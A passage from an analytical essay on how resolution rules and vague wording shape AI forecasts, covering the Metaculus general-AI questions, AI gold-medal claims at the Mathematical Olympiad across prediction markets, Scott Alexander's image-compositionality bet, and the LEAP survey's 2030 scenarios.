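To pass, the AI needs half the judges to rank it above just one of the five human participants. With four judges, a perfect imitation of a person would pass about 98% of the time, compared with 69% under the Loebner rules, so Barnett's version is fairer to a perfect chatbot. It is also harder for a flawed one, because the judges are experts with plenty of time.

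Comparing the two questions gives a rough idea of how many years the extra conditions add to the forecast. In October 2025 the median was 10 May 2029 for Barnett's Turing test and June 2033 for the "general" question, which also includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test but has looser rules about who the judges are. If the same people had answered both questions, most of the four-year gap would have to come from the other conditions. The most likely cause is the model car condition, because it requires a robot while the other two require only text, and leading models were already close to the top of MMLU. But 175 people had forecast Barnett's question, compared with about 1,800 for the "general" question, so part of the gap may just reflect who answered.

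Someone who reads June 2033 as a date for AI that can do intellectual work may therefore be reading a forecast about robot hands.

### Who runs the tests, and who rules?

Few AI companies have a business reason to test a system on a model Ferrari kit or revive a defunct chatbot contest. The original "weakly general" criteria allow for this by accepting a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could meet the conditions. The statement has to be about these conditions, so a general announcement that AGI has arrived, like those that followed GPT-6 Astra, isn't enough. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle it by majority vote.

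In the older text of the "general" question, a committee of the same kind can resolve the question on its own judgement, without a demonstration or a statement. The question can therefore resolve even if nobody runs the tests, but forecasters have to predict how two of the three committee members will vote. Metaculus staff decide separately whether a Turing test was well designed.

Both questions resolve to the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which can be well before anyone rules that it met the conditions. If a committee decided in 2028 that a model announced in October 2026 had qualified, the question would resolve to October 2026.

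This may explain why the Metaculus listing in late October 2026 still showed a quarter of the community's probability for the "weakly general" question falling before 23 September 2026, although that date had passed without a resolution. Some forecasters may have expected a backdated ruling, and others may have forgotten to update their forecasts.

### The title or the fine print?

Metaculus scores forecasts against the written criteria, but the title "When will the first general AI system be devised" may lead some forecasters to predict when general AI will arrive instead. The evidence on how many do this is mixed.

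Users can add "key factors" to a question and vote on how much they matter. The March 2026 copy of the "general" question at Longterm Wiki shows eight. The most popular were a war between China and Taiwan, with 84 votes, and strong US regulation of AI companies, with 52. None mentions a Turing test, a robot or a programming benchmark. The list would suit almost any question about AI progress, but this doesn't prove that people ignored the criteria, since a war would presumably delay every condition.

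Another comparison suggests that at least some forecasters do read the conditions. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, and in October 2026 the median was 28.1. Counting from the "weakly general" median of 3 September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the "general" question. Superintelligence arriving before general AI makes no sense if you go by the titles, but it's quite possible under the fine print, because a superintelligent system with no robot to control couldn't assemble the car. But medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, so the forecasts could also just be inconsistent.

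Some traders expect the conditions to be too easy to meet. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its creator would find it absurd to apply the term "AGI" to the system that resolves the "general" question. Hardly any money was at stake, so this is little more than a few people's opinion. Their reasoning is sound, though, because most of the eight tasks are short, and an AI system could do all of them and still be unable to carry out a project that takes a person months.

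The car could have the opposite effect, and delay the resolution for years after there is software that can do any office job.

### How the medians moved

Both questions were still open in late October 2026. Dated copies of their pages show how the forecasts changed:

| Date of copy | "Weakly general" median (middle half) | "General" median (middle half) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
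| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (Jan 2026 to June 2030) | | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 to June 2045) | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (Sept 2026 to Nov 2029) | 8 November 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

Earlier forecasts for the "weakly general" question were more optimistic. In May 2023 the community gave it a 25% chance by July 2024, and at one point the median forecast date was 18 October 2025.

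Between February and October 2025, the median forecast date for the "general" question moved more than three years later. AI systems didn't get worse in that time, so the change must have come from the forecasters. They may have become less optimistic about the pace of progress, or reconsidered the model car condition. About 300 more people had joined by October, and they may have been more sceptical than the earlier forecasters. The easier MMLU condition can't be the reason, whenever Metaculus introduced it, because an easier condition can only make the forecast date earlier.

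Over the following year the "general" median moved more than two and a half years earlier, mostly after March 2026, while the "weakly general" median moved only about six weeks earlier. Rapid progress in AI during this period is the natural explanation for the first shift, but it does not by itself explain why the second was so much smaller.

Part of the answer is that a date two years away has less room to move than one nearly eight years away. Every month without a resolution should also push the median a little later, so a median that stays put implies some news pointing to an earlier date. The pattern also fits the disputes over the criteria. If AI can already meet, or nearly meet, most of the four conditions, the remaining wait is for somebody to run the tests and somebody to rule on them, and better AI does little to shorten it.

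The medians can't show how much each explanation contributed, because a forecaster who becomes more optimistic about robots and one who decides that a five-minute Turing test is good enough both enter an earlier date.

### What explicit conditions are good for

Despite these problems, the written conditions in the Metaculus questions made it possible to dispute whether they had been met, which a question that asked only about AGI would not have allowed. Mollick could count three of the four conditions as met, and others could object to his count. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report* has a policy of grading a prediction with several conditions on all of them rather than on the easiest, which is the same rule as T = max(T1, ..., Tn). The report can't apply this policy to its "AGI 2027" prediction, which has no conditions.

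Written definitions also show when people only appear to disagree. In September 2026 the research firm Forrester declared that AGI had arrived, because GPT-6 Astra met a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester acknowledges that collaboration is the weakest part of its case, and that on this point its definition requires only that a system can clarify goals through back-and-forth. Both Metaculus questions were still open at the time. This is compatible with Forrester's claim, because its definition doesn't require a system to play Montezuma's Revenge or assemble a model car.

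Combining conditions can also make a milestone much better evidence. Suppose general AI would pass any one test 95% of the time and more limited AI would pass it 50% of the time. Passing one test then multiplies the odds that a system is general AI by 1.9. If the results of four such tests are independent, passing all four multiplies the odds by 13. If the tests are so similar that any system that passes one passes them all, passing all four still multiplies the odds by only 1.9. The best combination is a set of tests that general AI would nearly always pass and that limited AI would fail for different reasons. The model car test is different from the others, but a system that could do all the intellectual work people do might still fail it.

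## Resolution rules: how Mathematical Olympiad gold counted in some forecasts and not in others

It is too early to say how much the fine print of the two Metaculus questions on general AI will matter, but it already matters for forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). People on at least four platforms had forecast whether AI would reach gold-medal level. AI has now done so, but whether the achievement counts depends on each platform's rules.

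The IMO is an annual contest for high-school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems over two days, with 4.5 hours each day, and human experts give each proof up to seven points. According to Epoch AI (2025), roughly the top 8% get gold, and in seven of the ten years before 2025, gold required five complete solutions.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the first time AI had passed the gold threshold (Reuters, *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition*, 2025). The IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's score, while OpenAI's was self-reported. A year later a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote got all 42 points (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). A Huawei model did too, and Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold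 medal in 2026?* notes that the Olympiad's official graders verified both scores.

### Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8%

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were looking for a disagreement about AI progress that later events would settle, and they found one about the IMO. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes the probabilities they gave for AI reaching gold by the 2025 contest, at least 16% from Yudkowsky and 8% from Christiano.

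Yudkowsky originally gave his figure for the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems. He then noticed that the AI had to be open-source before the first day, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make his forecast false even if AI had the ability. He restated it as a forecast that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest. He later said that giving companies until December to attempt the 2025 problems would have raised his forecast from 8% to 10%.

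Shortly before the 2025 contest, he explained on Manifold how he would judge the result. The AI could write its proofs in Lean or in ordinary language, it had the same 4.5 hours a day as the students, and only complete solutions counted. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he would not require anyone to release anything.

Under those rules, DeepMind's score looks like a win for Yudkowsky, who gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did. An observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If the open-source clause had stayed in and the same score hadn't counted, the observer should instead have given Christiano slightly more weight than Yudkowsky, by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

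### Markets that named a dormant project as their source

Real-money markets relied on outside organisations to verify results. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* would pay out if an AI won the gold medal before 2026, as verified by the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. Polymarket's 2025 contract used the same two projects. According to the rules reproduced on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, the contract would resolve Yes if either source showed that an AI had "won the challenge/prize", and No otherwise.

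Neither project keeps a record of how AI does at the IMO. Each has its own conditions for winning.

The published rules of the IMO Grand Challenge require the AI to receive the problems in Lean and return proofs that Lean can check within ten minutes. Its developers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the IMO, and others must be able to reproduce the result easily. The page describes these rules as "only a preliminary proposal". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard called the challenge "basically an inactive idea from many years ago" in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024), a thread on the Lean community's message board. Its main organiser had lost interest after deciding that proofs in ordinary language were the way forward. The resolution of both markets therefore depended partly on a decision from an inactive project.

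The AIMO Prize is active and offers $5 million to the first publicly shared model to reach gold standard in an AIMO-approved competition. The model must write solutions that people can read, whereas the Grand Challenge required Lean code.

DeepMind's 2025 system was proprietary and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. When the Lean community discussed it in *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), nobody argued that it met the Grand Challenge rules. One participant suggested relaxing them because the IMO had checked the proofs. Thaman replied that you can't waive agreed criteria afterwards, and Buzzard said the rules were "absolutely" meant to require Lean-style provers and open-source methods.

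The last trades in the 2025 Polymarket contract were at 99.9 cents for No, which shows what traders expected but isn't an official ruling. Platforms also handle edge cases differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi staff member decides whether events fit the criteria, so two markets with the same sources could in principle resolve differently.

On an even stricter reading, an AI can get a gold-medal score but can never win the medal, because it can't enter the competition. The 2015 IMO regulations admit only contestants under twenty who haven't enrolled at a university, and countries choose them through national competitions.

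### Open, public or on time

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) at least had its main condition, that the AI be open-source, in the title. It was still open after the 2025 results, with an estimate of 15 August 2026. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022) asked about the equivalent programming contest and left "open-source" out of the title. It resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier than the community had forecast.

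*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that borrows most of Metaculus's conditions but drops the requirement that the AI be open-source. The bettor would "very much prefer" a closed-source AI. A gold medal for a closed-source model could therefore decide the bet without resolving the Metaculus question.

An open-source requirement also needs a release deadline. After its perfect score, RedNote said it would open-source the model "in the near future". That is too late for the Grand Challenge, which required release before the contest. It could be soon enough for AIMO, which requires sharing only by the time it awards the prize, though the score would still have to come from an approved competition.

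Whether a rule allows partial credit can also determine whether a result counts as gold. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, scored 30 on the 2026 problems in the company's own test, one point above that year's gold cutoff of 29. Christiano's rule and the Grand Challenge's count only complete solutions, which are worth seven points each. A score of 30 can include at most four complete solutions, so under either rule the model would get at most 28 points and miss gold.

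Manifold had several versions of the question. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* required the human time limits and a report by 20 August 2025, but no public release. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that people outside the laboratory could run the model. It resolved No on 29 July because none of the public models tested by the MathArena project came close to gold. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* has much looser criteria, and its answer for the mathematical Olympiad resolved Yes.

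So the same platform gave both answers within the same year, and both were correct.

| Question | Conditions that are easy to miss | Forecast before the result | Ruling, or last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: gold on any IMO by the end of 2025 | AI built before the contest; human time limits; Yudkowsky or Christiano has to acknowledge it | Yudkowsky 16% or more, Christiano 8%, traders 45% | The 2025 result appears to meet Christiano's rules |
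| Manifold: gold on IMO 2025 | Human time limits; reported by 20 August | 52% | The 2025 result appears to meet the rules |
| Manifold: gold on this Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Few | | Yes |
| Manifold: gold by an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 | Outsiders must be able to run it | | No |
| Metaculus: when an open-source AI wins gold | Has to be the most recent contest | Median 2026 (middle half 2025 to 2028) | Open after the 2025 result |
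| Kalshi: AI wins IMO gold this year | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets verify it | 30% | Deadline passed on 1 January 2026 |
| Polymarket: AI gold in 2025 | Grand Challenge or AIMO shows that an AI has won | | Last trades at 99.9 cents for No |
| Polymarket: AI gold in 2026 | Same as for 2025 | 82% | 15% to 22% after the perfect scores |

### Why the prices differed

Before the 2025 contest a trader on Manifold pointed out that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another replied that the money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If the only way to a Yes is through a gold-level performance, then

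P(Yes) = P(gold level) × P(rules met | gold level)

If everybody agreed that AI had a 70% chance of reaching gold level, a price of 30% would imply a 43% chance that a gold-level performance would also satisfy the rules. The real figure is uncertain because the platforms have different traders and Manifold uses play money. But the gap doesn't have to mean that anyone disagreed about AI's ability at mathematics.

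The 2026 Polymarket contract shows the second factor almost in isolation. Before the contest, Struct recorded trades at about 82 cents for Yes. After AI got perfect scores, Yes fell to between 15% and 22%. If traders' view of the rules had stayed the same, a gold-level performance should have raised the price, so they must have changed their minds about the rules. The remaining 15% to 22% was a forecast of whether either of two organisations would announce a winner by December. Anyone who quoted only the contract's title and price would have misreported that figure as the chance of AI reaching gold level, which it had already done.

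This market had only 99 traders and about $6,000 in volume before the contest, so a few careless buyers could have set the earlier price. But they had a warning in the 2025 contract, which had the same rules and about $1 million in volume and ended with Yes at a tenth of a cent.

Metaculus forecasts suggest roughly how much delay such conditions add. A 2025 copy of Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) also lists forecasts for related questions. Forecasters expected a publicly available language model to reach gold in January 2026 and an open-source AI in June 2026. For the AIMO prize, the probabilities for individual years added up to 109%. After scaling them to 100%, the median falls in early 2027, about a year later than the date for a publicly available model, although the standard of mathematics is the same. These gaps are approximate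 because the groups of forecasters differed, and one copy showed only 15 people forecasting on the public-model question.

### Gold or the hardest problem?

Even a forecast that resolved as intended could provide little information about AI. The score needed for a gold medal depends on how the students do, and people and machines find different problems hard. Epoch AI warned before the 2025 contest that "medals are a fickle metric". It gave DeepMind's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in Lean, a 70% chance of gold if DeepMind released its results, but only a 5% chance of showing impressive creativity.

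Christiano had seen the same problem years earlier. He worried mainly that a fairly traditional theorem prover would get gold in a lucky year by solving the two easiest problems along with geometry, inequalities and some types of equation that suit machines. He thought a machine was much less likely to solve hard combinatorics problems with unusual set-ups. He therefore separately forecast a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests.

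Christiano also committed to a rule for choosing the hardest problem. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, it would be problem 3. In 2024, AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost none of the students had managed. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under his rule, and AlphaProof failed it. Epoch AI found that AlphaProof had solved problem 6 with a long, tedious analysis of cases, roughly the kind of success Christiano wanted to exclude.

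In 2025, problem 6 was a combinatorics problem, and neither OpenAI nor DeepMind solved it. So Yudkowsky looks right about gold, but the event Christiano gave a 4% chance didn't happen within the forecast period.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the 2025 problems with what AI could already do, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The AI systems solved five problems, rated 5 to 25, and did not solve the sixth, rated 50. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 40 and 50, where a success would have been news. Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

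This argument is good on difficulty, though the ratings are one expert's judgement of what humans find hard. Epoch AI does credit the systems with being more reliable, since each had a single submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs. This reliability may matter more outside mathematics than solving one harder problem would have, because a lot of work needs to be right the first time and can't be checked by a proof assistant like Lean.

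### What the strict rules protect against

Yudkowsky's "foolish little" obstacle, that developers must release the model before the contest, ensures that the model hasn't trained on the solutions. IMO solutions appear online almost at once, and a model that trains on them can look more capable than it is. Traders on Manifold had a possible example from the American olympiad of March 2025. Leading language models scored below 5% at first, and about two weeks later Gemini 2.5 scored about 25%. It may just have been a better model, but an outsider can't rule out that it had seen the answers.

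People can also leak the answers through the prompt, without any training. A trader objected to the No resolution of Manifold's public-access market because researchers had reported gold-level results from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The market's author answered that the researchers had given the model hints. He added that any model would get through all six problems if the prompt contained the solutions and asked it to repeat them.

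Repeated attempts are harder to spot, but Christiano's rules don't allow a company to try a hundred systems and report whichever one got gold. If, for illustration, each system had a 3% chance of gold and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Time limits also prevent a system from qualifying by working far longer than human contestants can. AlphaProof took up to three days on some of its 2024 problems.

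All this is difficult to check from outside. The IMO's graders can confirm that a proof is correct, but the proof doesn't show how many others the company threw away. OpenAI's model was experimental, and Willison quotes the company as saying it didn't plan to release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months, so anyone who counted its score had to trust OpenAI.

Yet strict rules can exclude legitimate results. The creator of Manifold's time-limit market discussed this with traders and couldn't find any check that would stop every form of cheating and still have accepted DeepMind's silver-level result in 2024, even if that result had met the time limits, so he chose to trust the developers a little more. That seems the better choice for a forecast of what AI can do, at least when the IMO confirms the score. Requiring developers to release the model makes the result easier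 to verify, but requiring a particular committee to announce a winner mostly means that forecasters must also predict the announcement.

Loose rules can also lead a platform to void a market. Manifold had a sweepstakes version of the Yudkowsky and Christiano question, where winnings could be worth real money, and resolved it N/A. A comment on Manifold explained that the criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes market.

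### A risk category that disappeared

An organisation can also withdraw the measure that people are forecasting. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated its models' risk in four areas, one of which was persuasion. An AI Digest survey asked 421 people whether each rating would rise during 2025, and the median forecast was a 40% chance that persuasion would go from medium to high. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and Epoch AI's analysis of the results lists the outcome as N/A.

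The ratings in the other three areas all rose, but we can't tell from this how OpenAI would have rated persuasion. The missing rating also doesn't show that AI became less persuasive. Forecasters were predicting a company's decision about its own models, and some had explicitly considered whether OpenAI would be reluctant to report higher risks. Probably few considered that there might be no persuasion rating at all.

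The AI Digest treated the missing rating as no result, so nobody gained or lost. Under Polymarket's rules, the IMO contracts resolve No unless one of the two sources shows that an AI has won. When the required evidence is missing, a forecaster who is right about the AI therefore gets no score from the AI Digest but loses money on Polymarket.

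## Vague task descriptions and the people who judge them

The people who argued about Olympiad gold agreed on what a correct proof is. Other milestones describe the task in everyday words, such as drawing a scene correctly or making "rapid" progress, and somebody has to decide whether the result fits those words. In a $100 bet about pictures, that decision changed the date of the milestone by up to 33 months. Readers of a survey of AI experts could not tell what a headline percentage measured because the wording was similarly vague.

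### The image bet

In June 2022, OpenAI had just released DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It was bad at *compositionality*, which here means putting the right objects in the right relations. When Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, some of the pictures showed the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to go away within months. A commenter named Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general AI.

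They agreed on a bet, and Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would take the best image model that either of them could get access to and generate ten images for each of five prompts:

1. A woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass.
2. A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, as an oil painting.
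3. A child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail, as digital art.
4. An astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, as a 3D render.
5. A farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art.

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

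Three months later, Alexander declared in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. The robot with the basketball didn't look much like a farmer, but it had a little hat, and Alexander accepted it because the switch to robots had made that prompt harder. He had been stricter with DALL·E 2, rejecting its farmer for standing in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

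The numerical terms were much easier to apply. Another Google model, PARTI, satisfied two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh image. The limit was ten images, so Alexander scored it two out of five.

Readers objected to the verdict on Imagen, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, offered to check it. Its raters judged that Imagen had succeeded on only one prompt. Alexander then withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

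| Pictures from | System | Judge | Prompts satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Surge AI's raters | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, unofficially | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won | 5 |

On Alexander's own reading, AI reached the milestone in September 2022, but the official ruling came in June 2025, near the end of the three-year bet. The judge's strictness explains at most the 33 months between those dates, because nobody tested the models continuously and a strict judge might have accepted pictures from a few months before the deadline.

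### Where the raters split

Ten Surge AI raters judged each Imagen picture. Nine accepted the best cat picture, and the tenth objected that it didn't look like an oil painting or show much of a factory. They split five to five on the best llama picture. Some doubted that a globe near the llama's rear was a bell, some couldn't tell whether it hung from the llama or the robot was holding it, and some thought the robot looked more like a teenager than a child. Nobody accepted a farmer picture. The raters saw neither a farmer nor the inside of a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

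Even the cat prompt is ambiguous, because either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. Most raters assumed it was the cat.

Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts had been. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on a tail. Hiding the prompts prevents people from seeing a bell just because they expect one. But it is a harsher test than the bet called for, because people leave out a lot when they describe a picture. They didn't mention a factory in the cat picture either, though most raters who knew the prompt were satisfied with that picture.

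Edwin Chen (2024) reported Surge AI's second round of judging in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. DALL·E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer and came close with two pictures of the astronaut, who had to be holding a fox wearing lipstick. In the first, someone who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw a fox in red lipstick, but the fox was floating in front of the astronaut. In the second, the astronaut was holding the fox, but people took the lipstick for a cherry or a tongue.

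### Forecasting what a judge will say

People had been betting on Chen's verdict for a year. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) required the model to win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community prediction from 85 forecasters was 90%, but the question resolved No. Prediction market users had given 62%, and Alexander reports that some of them were outraged by the verdict.

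A forecaster on this question had to estimate how good the models would get and how strictly Chen would judge their pictures. DALL·E 3 came out before the end of 2023, so people could try the prompts themselves, and much of the remaining uncertainty was about Chen. One miss doesn't prove that 90% was unreasonable, since forecasts of 90% should be wrong one time in ten. The angry comments suggest that some people were confident about the pictures but hadn't thought enough about how Chen would judge them.

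Gwern's final ruling in 2025 also took some judgement. He was "willing to call the ball 'red'" because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This made little difference to the result, since GPT-4o had satisfied two more prompts than Alexander needed.

### Had AI mastered compositionality?

Alexander said his bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed mastery. Within an hour, Marcus had found half a dozen requests that GPT-4o got wrong. One was for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and GPT-4o failed it four times in a row.

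Marcus also argued that because the five prompts had been public for three years, they could have ended up in the training data, or developers could have trained on similar examples. Either would make success on those prompts weak evidence of how a model would do on other prompts.

In *Open Thread 390* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that he had already dealt with every objection except contamination, because his victory post included a harder prompt that GPT-4o failed. That prompt asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key. He suggested that the model was like a person trying to remember a long list after hearing it once. On contamination, he answered that GPT-4o could easily handle new prompts about as difficult as the original ones.

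Marcus's own tests support Alexander here. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it. Unlike the bet's prompts, that prompt hadn't been circulating since 2022, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. The requests that Marcus saw fail were mostly harder than the ones in the bet, and those failures show that the ability had limits.

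But Marcus is right about mastery, and the arithmetic of the bet helps his case. Alexander needed only one good image in ten. Suppose a model gets each image right with probability p, and the images are independent. The chance that it satisfies a prompt is then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If each picture has a 10% chance of being right, the chance of getting at least one right picture in ten, and so satisfying a given prompt, is 65%. The chance of satisfying at least three of the five prompts is 77%. A model that got four pictures out of five wrong would have a 99% chance of winning the bet, though nobody would say it had mastered the task. DALL·E 3 passed the farmer prompt with two good pictures out of ten. Alexander says GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, which is much better than the terms required.

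In 2022 Alexander said he wasn't claiming that Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality". By 2025 the bet's terms hadn't changed, but he was making a stronger claim about what they showed. The bet couldn't test Vitor's idea that a true solution would be as hard as general AI, because five prompts are far too few to establish one.

Marcus offered a new bet, predicting that such counterexamples would still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027. This bet is closer to what he and Alexander disagree about, but it's vaguer. He didn't say how many minutes of searching count as easy, or how complicated a request may be.

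Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms to get around Imagen's refusal to draw people, and had announced a victory, retracted it and announced another, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that he had behaved badly and apologised. His two victory posts also give different accounts of the robots. In 2022 he called them a "not-in-the-original-bet demand", but in 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to allow them. The bet had named a judge from the start, but Alexander did not ask him before declaring victory in 2022.

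### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

The first LEAP survey, in mid-2025, included a question about general progress in AI. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030, each covering a range of abilities:

| Ability | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
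| Research | AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by people | Publishable with ordinary editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as well as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing too |
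| Self-driving cars | Still can't go everywhere a human driver can | Can go everywhere a human driver can | Can also go off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional was in 2025 and the computing power it uses costs no more than the professional's salary for the same amount of time.

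Readers disagreed about how much progress the "slow" scenario involves. One critic thought it described general AI or something close to it, and considered it very unlikely by 2030. An author of the LEAP report later said that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy and colleagues, in the summary of their results, described it as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", with few improvements.

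None of these readings fits the text very well. In the slow scenario, AI can do only half of the day-long software jobs and rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, so it falls well short of most definitions of general AI. But the scenario also has household robots that routinely load the dishwasher, which would be a clear advance on 2025, so "plateau" is wrong too. AI may already have passed this scenario in mathematics, since a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026.

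An expert who expected AI to stop improving had no scenario to choose, though other scenario sets include one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In the lowest, "Progress stalls", AI's capabilities remain largely unchanged.

One of the LEAP authors defended the design. Respondents had to consider which scenario would be "best matching", so "slow" also covers any future with less progress than it describes, and "rapid" covers any future with more. The author thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and lowered the quality of the answers, and other LEAP questions covered the extremes.

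This is a reasonable defence of the question, but it changes how to read the answers. If slow, moderate and rapid are at 1, 2 and 3 on a scale of progress, and people choose the nearest scenario, then everything below 1.5 counts as slow, including no progress at all, and everything above 2.5 counts as rapid. AI could then fall well short of writing a prize-winning novel and still be in the "rapid" range. A reader who sees a percentage next to a description of such novels will probably take it as the chance that AI will write them. The author agreed that the results needed the "best matching" qualification.

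The choice is harder when some abilities advance faster than others. Suppose that in 2030 AI's software skills have reached the rapid level while robots are still at the slow one. A panelist who cares mostly about office work might choose "rapid", a roboticist might choose "slow", and somebody who averages the two would choose "moderate". The survey told respondents to choose the best match "in sum" and let them decide how much weight to give each ability.

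### A 30% share is not a 30% chance

Another problem with the question is that LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario when the institute surveys them in December 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

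Three invented forecasters who all answer 30% for "rapid" show the difference:

- Ana thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid. Otherwise, she thinks, none of them will.
- Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.
- Carla is certain that progress will be rapid, but expects 70% of the panel to have a higher bar and choose "moderate".

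The chance of rapid progress is 30% for Ana, zero for Ben and 100% for Carla. If R is the event that progress is rapid by the forecaster's own standard, a is the share of the panel who would choose "rapid" if R happened, and b is the share who would choose it if R didn't, then

expected share = P(R) × a + (1 − P(R)) × b

The expected share is guaranteed to equal P(R) only if the panel is unanimous and agrees with the forecaster, so that a = 1 and b = 0. Otherwise, one has to know a and b to work out the probability from the share. If every expert had assumed a = 80% and b = 20%, an average share of 23% would imply an average probability of 5%. With a = 60% and b = 5%, the same share would imply 33%. LEAP didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can recover the probability from the published figure.

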